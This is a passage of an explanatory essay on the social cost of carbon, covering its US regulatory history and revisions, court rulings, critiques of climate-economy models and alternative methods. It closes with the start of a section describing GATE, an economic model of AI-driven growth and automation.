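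The judges held that the fuel-economy law allowed, but did not require, setting standards by cost-benefit analysis. But an agency that used it could not "put a thumb on the scale" by leaving out the most important benefit of a stricter standard. The ruling did not require every agency to price carbon.

The judges also let the agency choose the figure, and for a while each agency chose its own. The Department of Transportation proposed $7 in one rule, then in another used $2 for harm to the United States and $33 for harm to the world. The Department of Energy used a range from $0 to $20, and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) published preliminary values of $40 and $68. In 2009 the Obama administration brought a dozen agencies and White House offices together to agree on common values.

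### How three models produced $21

In its *Technical Support Document* (2010), the Interagency Working Group on Social Cost of Carbon used DICE, PAGE and FUND, and kept each model's original damage function. It gave all three models the same range of climate sensitivities, based on Roe and Baker's formula, with a median of 3 °C and nothing above 10 °C. It also gave them five scenarios for population, output and emissions. Four assumed little or no new climate policy, and the fifth assumed that the world would stabilize greenhouse gases at 550 parts per million.

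Analysts then ran every combination of model and scenario and discounted the harm at three rates. This produced 45 probability distributions for each year of emissions. The group gave every model and every scenario equal weight and took the average at each discount rate. For a ton emitted in 2010, in 2007 dollars, the averages over the five scenarios were:

| | 5% | 3% | 2.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| DICE | $9.0 | $28.3 | $42.2 |
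| PAGE | $6.5 | $29.9 | $49.4 |
| FUND | −$1.4 | $6.0 | $13.6 |
| Average of the three | $4.7 | $21.4 | $35.1 |

The central value of $21 is an average of two models that gave almost $30 and one, FUND, that gave $6. FUND includes benefits of warming, such as faster crop growth from extra carbon dioxide, and assumes that people become less vulnerable as they grow richer. At a discount rate of 5 percent, it implies that emitting another ton slightly benefits the world. Giving FUND equal weight lowered the central value from $29 to $21. The group had no evidence for ranking the models and said it could not find a better way to estimate damage without starting its own research program. But weighting the models equally is also a judgment about how far to trust each one.

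The 3 percent discount rate matched existing government guidance and, roughly, the after-tax return on safe bonds. The group chose 5 percent because climate damage may be greatest when markets do well, and 2.5 percent because future interest rates are uncertain.

To account for worse-than-expected warming, the group added a fourth value of $65, the 95th percentile of the estimates at a 3 percent discount rate. This hardly answers Weitzman's concern about catastrophe, because the 95th percentile stays the same however bad the worst 5 percent of outcomes become. The group noted his dispute with Nordhaus and asked for more research.

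The group's decision to count harm worldwide had a larger effect than any of these. It reasoned that American emissions harm other countries and that the United States cannot solve the problem without their help. It estimated that Americans would suffer between 7 and 23 percent of the total harm, taking the lower figure from FUND and the higher from America's share of world output. Counting only American losses would therefore have reduced $21 to between $1.50 and $5.

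### Four revisions in ten years

The government has since changed the figure four times. The table shows the central value for a ton emitted in 2020, with the first two values converted to 2020 dollars:

| | Central value | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | about $32 | |
| 2013 | about $53 | New versions of the same three models |
| 2017 | about $7 | Only harm within the United States |
| 2021 | $51 | Harm to the whole world again |
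| 2023 | $190 | New models and a 2 percent discount rate |

In 2013 the Interagency Working Group on Social Cost of Carbon replaced DICE, PAGE and FUND with their latest versions. The central value for emissions in 2050 rose from $45 to $71 in 2007 dollars, an increase of about 60 percent. According to *Omitted Damages*, a report on what the SCC leaves out, the method was otherwise identical. The whole increase therefore came from three small teams revising their own models. The new versions of DICE and PAGE treated sea-level rise separately, and PAGE assumed that adaptation would cost more. FUND had new equations for farming and for the speed of warming.

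In March 2017 President Trump disbanded the working group and withdrew its reports. Agencies kept using the same models but counted only harm within the United States. They discounted future harm at 3 and 7 percent, which gave estimates of about $7 and $1 a ton.

One argument for using the domestic figure is that Americans pay most of the cost of American rules. Another is that most other US regulations are judged mainly by their effects on Americans, as Hahn and Ritz (2015) point out in *Does the Social Cost of Carbon Matter?* But if every country counted only its own losses, each would ignore most of the harm it causes and emit too much. The models also omit ways that damage abroad could affect the United States, such as migration and political instability.

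The 7 percent rate is harder to defend. The 2010 group had rejected it because it represents the return on private capital, while the models measure damage as lost consumption. In 2020 a federal court in California rejected the domestic approach in a case about methane leaks from wells on public land.

President Biden re-created the group on his first day in office. Its interim value of $51 was the last Obama-era figure, adjusted for inflation. Ten states sued, and a court in Louisiana barred the administration from using the estimates. An appeals court suspended that order, and the Supreme Court let the suspension stand in May 2022 (Otum, Pujari and Kelsh, 2022, *Despite Carbon Cost Win, Biden Climate Plans Still At Risk*). The states lost the appeal in April 2023 because an estimate has no legal effect until an agency uses it in a particular decision, so they could not show that the estimates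 themselves had harmed them.

### From $51 to $190

By then the models behind the $51 estimate were more than ten years old. In 2017 a panel of the National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine had advised the government to stop averaging three complete models and instead build the estimate from four separate modules, for the economy and population, the climate, damage, and discounting. Specialists could then update each module without waiting for someone to revise a whole model.

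The EPA followed this advice in its 2023 estimate. It replaced the five scenarios with probability distributions for population and economic growth up to 2300, and modeled the climate with FAIR, the small model from which Barrage and Nordhaus adapted their carbon cycle. It linked the discount rate to growth through the Ramsey rule, starting at about 2 percent, and averaged the results of three damage modules.

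One damage module comes from GIVE, the Greenhouse Gas Impact Value Estimator, which researchers at Resources for the Future, the University of California, Berkeley, and elsewhere built. When Kevin Rennert and colleagues published GIVE in *Nature* in 2022, it gave an SCC of $185. Deaths from heat and cold accounted for $90 of this, farming for $84, energy use for $9 and rising seas for $2.

Another module comes from the Data-driven Spatial Climate Impact Model (DSCIM), built by the Climate Impact Lab, a group of American research institutions. The lab divided the world into about 24,000 regions and used local records to estimate how heat affects deaths, harvests, energy use and work. The third module is Howard and Sterner's pooled analysis of published damage estimates, the source of the pessimistic variant of DICE-2023.

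At a 2 percent discount rate, the three modules gave $190, $190 and $200, whereas the old models had differed by a factor of five at the central rate. The agreement is reassuring but weaker than it looks, because the modules share their discount rates and their projections of growth and warming. The GIVE and DSCIM estimates also depend heavily on deaths and on how the modeler values them. In GIVE, the value of a life is proportional to national income, so a death in a country one tenth as rich as the United States counts for one tenth as much. Valuing all lives at the American level would raise the SCC considerably. Neither module includes the loss of species or the effects of war.

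Most of the increase from $51 comes from the lower discount rate, though the share depends on which change is made first. GIVE produces $80 at 3 percent, so changing the modules first adds $29, and then lowering the rate adds $105. In 2020, New York State applied a 2 percent rate to the old models and got about $125. In that order, the lower rate adds $74 and the new modules add about $60. DICE-2023, a much simpler model, produces $170 at 2 percent. Someone who objects to the $190 therefore has more to gain from disputing the discount rate than the new damage research.

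### Climate harm disappears from the accounts

On his first day back in office in January 2025, President Trump signed an order disbanding the working group again and withdrawing its estimates. He also told the EPA to consider eliminating the SCC from all federal permits and regulations. In May the White House told agencies not to put a dollar value on greenhouse gas emissions unless a law plainly required it.

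The January order also asked the EPA to review its *endangerment finding*, the agency's 2009 conclusion that greenhouse gases endanger public health and welfare. The finding legally obliged the EPA to limit emissions from new vehicles. In February 2026 the EPA repealed the finding and all its greenhouse gas standards for cars and trucks.

*5 highlights in EPA's big climate rollback* (Guillén and Chemnick, 2026) reports that the EPA justified the repeal by arguing that the Clean Air Act covers only pollution with local or regional effects, and that American vehicles contribute too little to global warming for the standards to matter. The agency did not base the repeal on a challenge to climate science.

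The second argument doesn't show that the harm is small. Even a tiny amount of warming can be costly, because it affects the world economy for centuries.

EPA's press release *What They Are Saying* (2026) said the repeal would save Americans more than $1.3 trillion. The savings come from cheaper vehicles and fewer chargers, but Guillén and Chemnick found a table in the rule that also lists almost $1.5 trillion in added costs to Americans through 2055, mostly for fuel, repairs and insurance. By the agency's main estimate, the repeal would therefore cost more than it saves, even if climate damage is left out.

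The EPA also ran three scenarios that were more favorable to the repeal. If oil fell to $47 a barrel, the repeal would produce a gain of $250 billion. If the analysis ignored fuel costs after the first two and a half years of a vehicle's life, the gain would be almost $800 billion. With both assumptions, it would be $920 billion. The EPA defended the cutoff by citing studies suggesting that buyers don't fully consider future fuel costs. That may explain which vehicles people buy, but owners still have to pay for fuel after the cutoff.

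None of the four scenarios assigns a dollar value to climate harm or to illness from dirtier air. The Congressional Research Service's *Clean Air Act* (2026) contrasts this with the EPA's analyses of the 2024 vehicle standards, which valued both. The EPA projects that the repeal will add the equivalent of 8.3 billion tons of carbon dioxide through 2055.

A rough calculation shows that counting the omitted harm can turn a scenario's gain into a loss, depending on which administration's SCC the analyst uses. At $7 a ton, the extra emissions do about $58 billion of harm, and three of the four scenarios still show a gain. At $51, the harm is about $420 billion, which turns the cheap-oil scenario into a loss. At $190, it is almost $1.6 trillion, and all four scenarios show a loss. The calculation treats every gas as carbon dioxide and ignores both the rise in the SCC over time and the discounting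 of later emissions, which work in opposite directions.

Leaving out climate harm has the same effect as valuing it at zero, which the Ninth Circuit rejected in 2008. But that ruling may not apply to the EPA's repeal of its standards. In the 2008 case, NHTSA had used cost-benefit analysis to set its standard, while the EPA says it is basing the repeal on its interpretation of the law.

### Did the number change any rules?

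Michael Greenstone, an economist who helped lead the first working group, told Alabama Public Radio (2016) that agencies had used the SCC in rules for power plants, trucks, microwave ovens, clothes washers "and on and on and on." This wide use doesn't show that agencies would have chosen different rules without the number.

Hahn and Ritz tested this with every major federal rule from May 2008 to April 2013 that put a dollar value on carbon emissions and reported full costs and benefits. They split some rules into parts, which gave them 53 analyses, and compared the results with and without the benefit of lower carbon emissions. Benefits exceeded costs either way in 50 analyses, and costs exceeded benefits either way in the other three, so including the social cost of carbon (SCC) never changed whether the chosen policy was better than doing nothing. Lower carbon emissions made up about 14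 percent of net benefits on average.

The main reason is that most of these rules also saved energy or reduced other pollution. Even the limits on vehicle emissions, which were written to fight climate change, paid for themselves through lower fuel bills. Hahn and Ritz found exceptions when they broke the rules into smaller parts or changed the discount rate. For one class of vending machine, pricing carbon turned a loss of $3 million into a gain of $9 million.

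The SCC could still affect how strict a rule was. For 43 policies, agencies had published figures for at least one alternative they rejected. Including the SCC changed which option had the highest net benefits for 12 of the 43, and the agency chose that option for six of those 12.

Hahn and Ritz estimated that the SCC affected about one decision in eight. Agencies chose the top-ranked option 58 percent of the time. Hahn and Ritz put the chance of any other option at about 11 percent, so moving into first place raised an option's chances by 47 percentage points. The SCC changed which option ranked first in 28 percent of cases, and 47 percent of 28 percent is about 13 percent.

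This is the best available estimate, but it rests on the strong assumption that agencies choose the top-ranked option because of its rank. They may choose it for other reasons, in which case the true share is smaller. Most of the 43 policies were energy standards for appliances and equipment, because other agencies rarely published enough detail about the options they rejected. The method can't detect rules that an agency proposed only because it had an SCC, although Hahn and Ritz think there were few, since laws and court orders usually determine what agencies regulate.

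The study also ends before the higher values came into use. In its 2024 standards for cars and lighter trucks, the EPA used the $190 estimate and reported net benefits of $99 billion a year, including $72 billion in climate benefits. Climate was by then the largest benefit, but the rule's benefits would have exceeded its costs without it. The SCC probably has more influence on how strict a rule is when its value is this high, but nobody has repeated the study for this period.

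### What judges require

Manufacturers of commercial refrigerators challenged the SCC directly after the Department of Energy used it to support new efficiency standards. According to Palenik (2020), in *The Social Cost of Carbon in the Courts*, they complained that the government hadn't named the people who produced the estimates, that nobody had peer-reviewed the inputs, and that the damage functions were arbitrary. The last complaint is essentially Pindyck's. The manufacturers also objected that the department compared benefits to the whole world with costs to Americans alone.

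The department had answered these points briefly when it issued the rule. It admitted the uncertainties, referred to the 2010 report for the choice of inputs, and noted that the three models came from peer-reviewed research. In 2016 a federal appeals court found this answer sufficient. It also held that the department had "acted reasonably" in counting global benefits, because emissions cause harm around the world.

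*Zero Zone, Inc. v. United States* was a victory for the SCC, but it is little evidence that the damage functions are right. The judges asked whether the department had satisfactorily explained how the facts supported its choice. A regulator can meet that standard with a disputed model if it explains why it used the model and admits the model's weaknesses.

By the same standard, agencies can often decline to use the SCC. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, which approves gas pipelines and terminals, argued that economists disagreed about the discount rate and that no rule defined how much harm was significant. An appeals court accepted this argument in 2016. Palenik finds that courts seldom require an agency to use the SCC unless the agency has already put a dollar value on a project's benefits and relied on that value.

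A coal mine in Montana met that condition. The agency reviewing its expansion had estimated the wages and taxes the mine would generate, but not the cost of the emissions. In 2017 a judge called the omission arbitrary and stopped most of the new mining. When the company asked the court to relax the order, the judge used the SCC to weigh the public interest. The emissions would cost between $277 million and $2.5 billion a year, compared with economic benefits of $93 million. Even the lowest estimate was three times the benefits, so the ninefold uncertainty didn't affect the decision.

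In this case the SCC had a documented effect on an outcome. Other judges have since read the requirement more narrowly. In 2018 and 2019, courts in Colorado and Washington, D.C., let federal agencies approve oil and gas plans without using the SCC, even though the agencies had published figures for income or royalties.

### The advice to start slowly

Long before agencies adopted the SCC, economists used the same models to advise on how fast to cut emissions. In 2007 Nordhaus described the typical result as a "climate-policy ramp," with modest cuts at first and steep ones later. The ramp follows largely from discounting and from DICE's assumption that clean technology becomes cheaper whether or not anyone uses it.

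In a 1996 paper in *Nature*, Tom Wigley, Richard Richels and Jae Edmonds reached a similar conclusion without estimating damage. They looked for the cheapest way to keep carbon dioxide below a given concentration, and found that emissions could follow their usual course for some years before falling steeply. Waiting would let companies keep running existing power plants until they wore out and give engineers time to develop better ones. They warned that this was not a case for doing nothing, because the later cuts would require new technology and early planning.

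This advice is easy to document, but it is much harder to show that it caused delay. Actual carbon prices were a small fraction of the optimal price in DICE. Governments had done far less than even Nordhaus recommended, so his advice can't have been what held them back from doing more. It may still have made faster cuts look economically careless, or let politicians cite the slow start and ignore the carbon tax he recommended with it. Nobody has measured either effect.

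A slow start isn't always optimal in the models either. The planner cuts emissions much faster when DICE-2016 includes the inertia that Grubb and colleagues added, or when DICE-2023 uses a discount rate of 2 percent. The case for a gradual start therefore depends on particular assumptions about costs and discounting, and economists who presented it as a general finding of the field overstated their case.

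### Models paid for by the oil industry

*Weaponizing economics* (2022), by the historian Benjamin Franta, examines a more deliberate use of economic models. From the 1990s to the 2010s, the American petroleum industry hired a small group of economic consultants, many of them at Charles River Associates, to estimate what proposed climate policies would cost. Franta found that their models exaggerated the costs and ignored the benefits, and that politicians and newspapers often presented the results as independent research.

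These models calculated how a carbon tax or an emissions limit would affect output, jobs and energy prices, but left out the damage from warming. DICE, a cost-benefit model, includes both the cost of abatement, Λ, and the climate damage, Ω. The consultants kept only Λ, so every policy looks worse than doing nothing. Such a study can still help compare two ways of reaching the same target, but it can't show whether the target is worth reaching.

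President Trump cited one of these estimates in June 2017, when he announced that the United States would leave the Paris climate agreement. He said the agreement could eliminate 2.7 million American jobs by 2025. The figure came from a study by the consulting firm NERA for the US Chamber of Commerce and another business group. NERA responded that he had used its results selectively and that the study was not a cost-benefit analysis of the agreement.

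Franta goes further and argues that the consultants played a key part in defeating carbon pricing and keeping the United States out of international agreements. The records of who paid for the studies and who quoted them are good evidence that opponents found the work useful, but weaker evidence that it decided the outcome. In July 1997 the Senate voted 95 to 0 against joining any climate treaty that would seriously harm the American economy or that set no limits for developing countries. The industry's figures supported the first objection, but senators could have voted that way because of the second, or because their states produced coal and oil.

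## Deciding whether to rely on the model or use an alternative

The oil industry's consultants reached one-sided answers by leaving climate damage out of their models. Pindyck thinks economists working in good faith can also get almost any answer from IAMs that include climate damage, and that governments would make better climate policy without IAMs. Officials would still have to decide how much to pay to avoid a ton of emissions, so the case against IAMs depends partly on how well the alternatives work.

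### Pindyck's verdict and his case for a carbon price

Pindyck's 2013 article, subtitled "What Do the Models Tell Us?", opens its abstract with the answer "Very little." He argued that because modelers choose the discount rate and make up the damage function, they can obtain "almost any result one desires," and that the calculation makes the result look more precise than it is. He also argued that economists can't use the models to learn about catastrophe, which he considers the main driver of the social cost of carbon (SCC). He still credited Nordhaus's first model with helping economists understand how emissions, warming and the economy are connected. In a 2017 sequel on the use and misuse of models, he repeated his criticism and rejected Monte Carlo runs as a remedy.

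The choice of discount rate can change DICE-2023's estimate of the social cost of carbon thirteenfold, but even the lowest of these estimates is well above zero, which is the value American agencies have used when they had no estimate. The claim that such models can produce "almost any result" is therefore too strong.

Pindyck wanted governments to cut emissions without waiting for better knowledge. He described the cuts as insurance, in which society pays to make an unlikely catastrophe less likely. He saw a case for starting with a carbon tax at the US government's figure, which was then $21 or $33 a ton, and adjusting it as economists learned more. The tax would also establish that emissions have a cost. In a 2013 article for the Cato Institute, he wrote that a tax of $10 a ton would add about 10 cents to a gallon of gasoline, so this one would add roughly 20 to 30 cents.

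The insurance argument justifies a carbon price, but it doesn't determine how high the price should be. A homeowner deciding how much to pay for fire insurance needs some idea of the odds of a fire and the value of the house. The $21 and $33 figures were averages from three IAMs, so Pindyck's proposed starting point came from the models he wanted to replace.

### The case for keeping the models

Any decision about emissions puts a value on them. Suppose a government adopts a rule that costs $60 for each ton it prevents and rejects another that costs $100. Unless the rules differ in their other effects, the government has valued a ton at between $60 and $100. That value implies a view of future damage and a discount rate, even if no official discussed either.

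When the US Bureau of Land Management approved a coal mine expansion in a Colorado national forest, it analyzed the costs and benefits but left out the harm from emissions, saying that no standard method existed for measuring it. A judge ruled in 2014 that the bureau had in effect set the social cost of carbon at zero, and that this was arbitrary (Metcalf and Stock, 2017, *Integrated Assessment Models and the Social Cost of Carbon*).

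A modeler has to write such assumptions down, which lets other people find and change them. Pindyck could criticize Nordhaus's time preference because Nordhaus had published it. A model also keeps the assumptions consistent with one another, which Nordhaus lists first among the uses of IAMs. For example, faster economic growth raises emissions and makes future people richer, so each dollar they lose matters less. Someone judging by intuition might count only one of these effects.

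Many modelers also say they want insight more than prediction. C2ES, an American climate policy group, sums up this view in the title of its article *Economic Models Provide Insights Not Numbers*. Weyant (2014), in *Integrated assessment of climate change*, thinks the models have been especially useful for finding which inputs matter most and which policies work under a wide range of assumptions. Critics have used DICE in the same way. Grubb and colleagues changed its abatement costs and Dietz and colleagues changed its climate equations, so each group could measure how much the fault it had identified mattered.

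This defense works best for a small model that one person can read and alter, and is less convincing for an official estimate. Government analysts made 150,000 runs at each discount rate to produce the 2010 figures, but the runs used the damage functions of only three models. Someone who saw only the central value of $21 would not know that. Pindyck wrote in *The Social Cost of Carbon Revisited* (2018) that a complex model "throws a curtain over our lack of knowledge." Weyant attributes much of the uncertainty to incomplete science rather than to how economists build models. If he is right, other methods will be uncertain too, but that doesn't make an IAM's estimate any more reliable.

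Metcalf and Stock nevertheless think regulators need a number and a measure of its uncertainty. They compared the government's process with five alternatives: a value of zero, a separate figure for each agency, an average of carbon prices already charged elsewhere, a single official model, and a panel of experts. Their criteria included whether a method used the best science, whether outsiders could reproduce the result, and whether it was protected from political influence. They preferred the existing process, with regular updates and outside review.

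Some of these criteria favor models from the start, because anyone with the code can reproduce a model's calculation even if it is wrong. The process also had little protection from politics. Metcalf and Stock's article appeared in early 2017, and President Trump disbanded the working group that March.

### Asking experts about catastrophe

Pindyck's alternative is to ask specialists how much economic harm climate change might do, without asking how the harm would come about. In his 2013 article he compared this to judging the risk of nuclear war between the United States and the Soviet Union. Analysts had no data for reliable odds, so they based their estimates on events that seemed plausible, and those estimates still helped in evaluating arms control agreements.

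In the spring of 2016 Pindyck emailed 6,833 authors of highly cited publications on climate change and its effects. He asked each of them for:

- the probability that, without new policies, climate change would reduce world output in 2066 by at least 2, 5, 10, 20 and 50 percent
- the most likely loss in 2066 and in 2150
- the growth rate of emissions without new policies, and the rate needed to make a loss of 20 percent or more very unlikely
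- the right discount rate

About 1,000 people replied. After Pindyck removed unusable answers and outliers, 534 responses remained. He fitted a probability curve to the answers about losses and calculated

average SCC = (present value of output saved by preventing losses of 20 percent or more) / (present value of emissions prevented)

He illustrates the method with an imaginary expert who sees a 9 percent chance of losing at least 20 percent of output in 50 years. Ruling out those outcomes lowers the expected loss from 5.1 to 2.3 percent. In a $75 trillion economy, with a discount rate of 4 percent, the benefit over all future years is worth $89 trillion. To get that benefit, emissions must fall by 2 percent a year instead of rising by 2 percent, which prevents 1.1 trillion tons of emissions after discounting. Dividing the benefit by the tons gives $81 a ton.

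Raising the discount rate from 2.5 to 6 percent lowers this result only from $121 to $65, because Pindyck discounts both the benefits and the tons. The average SCC is therefore much less sensitive to the discount rate than DICE's figure. But it measures the average benefit per ton of a program large enough to prevent a catastrophe. A regulator judging a refrigerator standard needs to know the harm from each additional ton, which could be quite different.

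The survey gave these results, per ton of carbon dioxide:

| Respondents | Number | Thin-tailed curve | Fat-tailed curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 534 | $209 | $295 |
| Economists | 157 | $149 | $348 |
| Climate scientists | 307 | $200 | $270 |
| Confident in their probabilities | 230 | $108 | $138 |
| Confident, with more outliers removed | 212 | $67 | $86 |

All of these exceed the roughly $40 that the US government was using, mainly because many respondents thought disaster quite likely. The curves fitted to the full sample imply about a 26 percent chance that climate change will cost the world at least a fifth of its output by 2066.

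Pindyck removed the damage function, but other choices now determine the estimate. Two curves fit the economists' answers almost equally well, yet one gives an SCC more than twice as high as the other. The economists' SCC is lower than the climate scientists' with the thin-tailed curve but higher with the fat-tailed one. Pindyck also leaves the reader to decide which answers to include and how much weight to give them. Giving more weight to economists and confident respondents, and removing more outliers, results in an SCC of about $80, while counting everyone equally results in about $200.

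The method also still needs an equation for how losses grow after 2066. Pindyck used

loss in year t = maximum loss × (1 − e^(−βt))

and set β from the answers about 2066 and 2150. With the full sample's value of 0.0024, a world that loses half its output after 50 years loses all of it after about 107 years, and the calculated loss then continues past 100 percent. Nobody can lose more than everything, so this pushes his estimates up. It is the same kind of extrapolation that he criticized in IAMs.

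He also acknowledges that the 20 percent threshold is somewhat arbitrary, that people with strong views may have been more likely to reply, and that some may have exaggerated to influence policy. The answers are also not independent of the models. Weyant cites a review that found 27 independent studies of the SCC, 19 of which used versions of DICE, PAGE or FUND, so many respondents had probably learned about climate damage from those models.

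Metcalf and Stock object to replacing IAMs with an official panel that couldn't use them. That restriction would exclude many of the people who know most about the subject, and governments usually choose panels to represent a range of views. A panel's honest answer may also be too broad for a regulator to use in judging a rule. In a 2009 report requested by Congress, a National Research Council committee reviewed the evidence on climate damage and concluded that the SCC could be anywhere from $1 to $100.

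Howard and Sylvan (2016), in *The Wisdom of the Economic Crowd*, combined the two approaches. They surveyed economists about damage and discounting and put the answers into the 2013 version of DICE. The SCC rose more than tenfold in most of their scenarios. This shows how far Nordhaus's inputs were from the views of the economists who replied, but not which were right.

### Starting from a target

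Another way to avoid the damage function is to choose a limit on warming or emissions first, as users of process-based IAMs typically do. The carbon price is then what it costs to cut the last ton required to meet the limit.

Britain adopted this method in 2009. Its government had previously valued carbon by estimating the damage it causes, but the Climate Change Act of 2008 required the country to cut emissions by 80 percent by 2050. Officials therefore switched to prices consistent with the country's targets, £70 a ton in 2030 and £200 in 2050, plus or minus 50 percent. For 2020 they used £25 for power plants and factories in the European emissions trading system, and £60 for cars, home heating and everything else. A ton does the same harm whichever sector emits it, but the prices differed because each sector had its own target, and the one for power plants and factories was cheaper to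 meet.

In 2019 Britain changed its target for 2050 to net zero, meaning it would remove as much greenhouse gas from the air as it still emitted. Two years later, without using any new estimate of climate damage, the government raised the price for 2030 to £280, more than three times the earlier figure after inflation.

The economists Nicholas Stern and Joseph Stiglitz favor setting a temperature target and then finding the cheapest way to meet it, because they think IAMs handle extreme risks badly. A commission they chaired concluded in 2017 that meeting the Paris Agreement's temperature goal required a carbon price of $40 to $80 per ton of CO2 by 2020 and $50 to $100 by 2030, along with other policies. The argument for a target is that scientists can describe the physical dangers of 3 °C of warming much better than economists can price them. Governments have also agreed on targets, so analysts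 can help meet them cheaply without first settling how much climate damage would cost.

But whoever chooses the target has to weigh damage against cost, and can do so without explaining how. Nordhaus calculated that damage severe enough to justify a 2 °C limit in the 2016 version of DICE would imply an SCC of about $200. Someone who supports the limit may well expect damage that severe, and the planner in DICE-2023 stays below 2 °C when the modelers use Howard and Sterner's damage estimates. Others may support it because they discount the future less or fear catastrophe more, and the target alone doesn't show which of these reasons is behind it. Pindyck, who also dislikes IAMs, points out that nobody knows whether the international targets are the best ones for society.

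Fixed targets can also have an odd effect when clean technology turns out to be more expensive than expected. If it costs twice as much, the carbon price needed to meet the target rises, and the government pays more for each ton even though the harm per ton is unchanged. A planner using a cost-benefit model would cut emissions less.

The carbon price needed to meet a temperature target also depends on the model used to calculate it. Improving only the climate equations in DICE-2016 cut the initial price for a 2 °C target by two thirds. In 2020 Noah Kaufman of Columbia University and several colleagues proposed a way to reduce this dependence. A government would first choose a net-zero date and an emissions path to reach it. Analysts would then estimate the price needed to follow that path for only the next decade or so, without having to guess the cost of eliminating the last ton in 2050.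 They would repeat the estimate as technology changed.

For the United States, Kaufman and his colleagues estimated that reaching net zero by 2050 would require a carbon price of $52 a ton in 2025. Moving the target date to 2060 lowered the price to $32, and moving it to 2040 raised it to $93. The shorter forecast makes the calculation more reliable, but the choice of target date changes the price almost threefold.

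### Three misuses of energy models

*Avoiding misuses of energy-economic modelling in climate policymaking* (Kaufman and Bataille, 2025) describes three situations in which energy models mislead policymakers.

One mistake is using a model to look too far ahead. The IPCC's 2022 report estimated that limiting warming to 2 °C would reduce world output in 2050 by 1.3 to 2.7 percent. Kaufman and Bataille call this range "effectively meaningless" because the underlying models can't represent how much energy systems might change by then. They are more confident in long-range projections of warming from a given emissions path, because the physics is fairly well understood. Their objection applies equally to Britain's £200 price for 2050.

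Analysts also use models to judge policies whose main effects the models leave out. The International Monetary Fund simulated green industrial policy, in which a government supports clean industries at home. Its main scenario counted only one kind of benefit, the spread of useful knowledge between firms, and the Fund concluded that such policies are worthwhile only under strict conditions. Other studies have predicted growth and millions of jobs while leaving out the harm from trade barriers and misdirected spending. As a result, policymakers get confident but contradictory advice. Kaufman and Bataille would prefer analysts to admit that they can't calculate the net effect.

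The third misuse comes from too little detail, because a model's cheapest plan can't include options that the modeler left out. Until recently, models of the whole economy included few ways to cut steelmaking emissions other than capturing the carbon dioxide from coal-fired furnaces. Capture was expensive, so the models postponed deep cuts far into the future. More detailed studies have since found fairly cheap savings of 25 to 30 percent from using steel more efficiently or replacing it. They have also identified furnaces that use hydrogen instead of coal.

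Kaufman and Bataille recommend smaller modeling exercises within a process of *adaptive management*, in which officials set a goal, try a policy, measure what happens and revise the policy. For example, Britain's government sets five-year limits on emissions 12 years in advance, and an independent committee reviews progress and recommends changes. California has adjusted its electric-car sales requirements in a similar way. Members of the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, regularly revised the schedule for phasing out those chemicals.

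Kaufman and Bataille picked three successes, which don't show how often the approach fails. The approach also works only where results arrive in time to be useful. A regulator can learn within a few years whether people are buying electric cars, but nobody will learn what 3 °C of warming costs until it is too late to avoid the warming. Adaptive management can therefore correct mistakes about the cost of abatement much sooner than mistakes about damage.

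### Policies that do tolerably well in many scenarios

Analysts can look for a policy that does reasonably well under many sets of assumptions, rather than the best policy under one. Robert Lempert and colleagues at the RAND Corporation, an American research organization, developed a method for this called *robust decision making*. Analysts run several possible policies through a model under hundreds or thousands of different assumptions. They identify the conditions in which each policy does badly, change the policy to reduce the problem, and run it again. People don't have to agree beforehand on how likely each set of assumptions is.

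A common way to compare the policies is by *regret*, which is how much worse a policy does in a given scenario than the best policy for that scenario. In the following invented example, the costs include both abatement and climate damage, as a percentage of consumption:

| Policy | Cost if damage is mild | Cost if damage is severe | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow cuts | 2.5 | 12.5 | 5.5 |
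| Moderate cuts | 3 | 7.5 | 0.5 |
| Fast cuts | 5 | 7 | 2.5 |

Moderate cuts are close to the best policy in both scenarios, though not the best in either. They have the lowest expected cost when the probability of severe damage is between 9 and 80 percent. People who disagree strongly about the climate can therefore support the same policy, and an analyst doesn't need to make them argue over an exact probability.

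This is the most useful of the three alternatives when a policy has such an advantage, and it uses IAMs rather than replacing them. But the result depends on which scenarios the analyst includes. Suppose the analyst adds a third in which damage is catastrophic and the costs are 50 percent with slow cuts, 30 percent with moderate cuts and 14 percent with fast cuts. The largest regret is now 36 points for slow cuts and 16 for moderate cuts but still 2.5 for fast cuts, so fast cuts become the best choice. The result is the same whether the catastrophe has a probability of one in ten or one in a million, because the regret calculation doesn't use probabilities.

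Seeking robustness doesn't always lead to stronger action. Metcalf and Stock cite research on monetary policy in which uncertainty about the economy led to more caution in one model and a more aggressive response in another. In climate policy, cutting emissions too fast and cutting them too slowly can both be costly mistakes. An analyst will tend to recommend slow cuts if the scenarios include ruinously expensive clean energy but no climate catastrophe, and fast cuts if they include the catastrophe but not the expensive energy.

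## Building an integrated assessment model of AI

An analyst who compares policies across many scenarios still needs a model to calculate what happens in each one. For AI, the closest counterpart to DICE is GATE, the Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model, which Epoch AI released in March 2025. In its default run, the world economy grows by 23 percent in 2027. GATE calculates how fast AI advances, but *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), written for the Anthropic Institute, part of the AI company Anthropic, lets the user assume it.

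### From dollars to digital workers

GATE begins with spending on chips. In *GATE*, a dollar of AI hardware bought in 2025 performs about 10^18 operations a year. Research makes later chips better:

growth rate of chip efficiency = θ × H^(−φ) × (research spending)^λ

H is the current efficiency and θ is a constant. With the default λ of 0.14, doubling research spending speeds up progress by only 10 percent. The exponent φ makes progress harder as efficiency rises. Software follows the same equation with its own values, and each doubling of software efficiency slows further growth by about 20 percent. Better software improves every chip already in use, but better chip designs help only when someone buys the new chips. About 30 percent of the chip stock wears out each year.

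Effective compute is the capacity of the chips multiplied by the efficiency of the software. Part of it trains new AI systems and the rest runs existing ones. Training determines which tasks AI can do, although a system that works longer on a problem can do somewhat harder tasks. By default, a hundredfold increase in running time can replace a tenfold increase in training, up to the equivalent of about 300 times as much training.

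The next equation converts this capability, C, into the share of tasks that AI can do:

share = 0.1 + 0.9 × (log C − log C₀) / (log T − log C₀)

T is the effective compute at which AI can do every task, 10^36.5 operations by default. C₀, about 10^30.6, is the point where automation starts to rise above its initial 10 percent. Between the two, every tenfold increase in effective compute automates another 15 percent of all tasks.

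The compute left over from training supports what Epoch calls digital workers, each equivalent to one person doing a task. A digital worker needs 10^15 operations a year for the easiest task and 10^24 for the hardest, which is roughly the yearly capacity of 30 Nvidia H100 chips. Epoch estimates that the AI hardware available at the start of 2025 could have supported about 10,000 digital workers on the hardest task.

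### From digital workers to output

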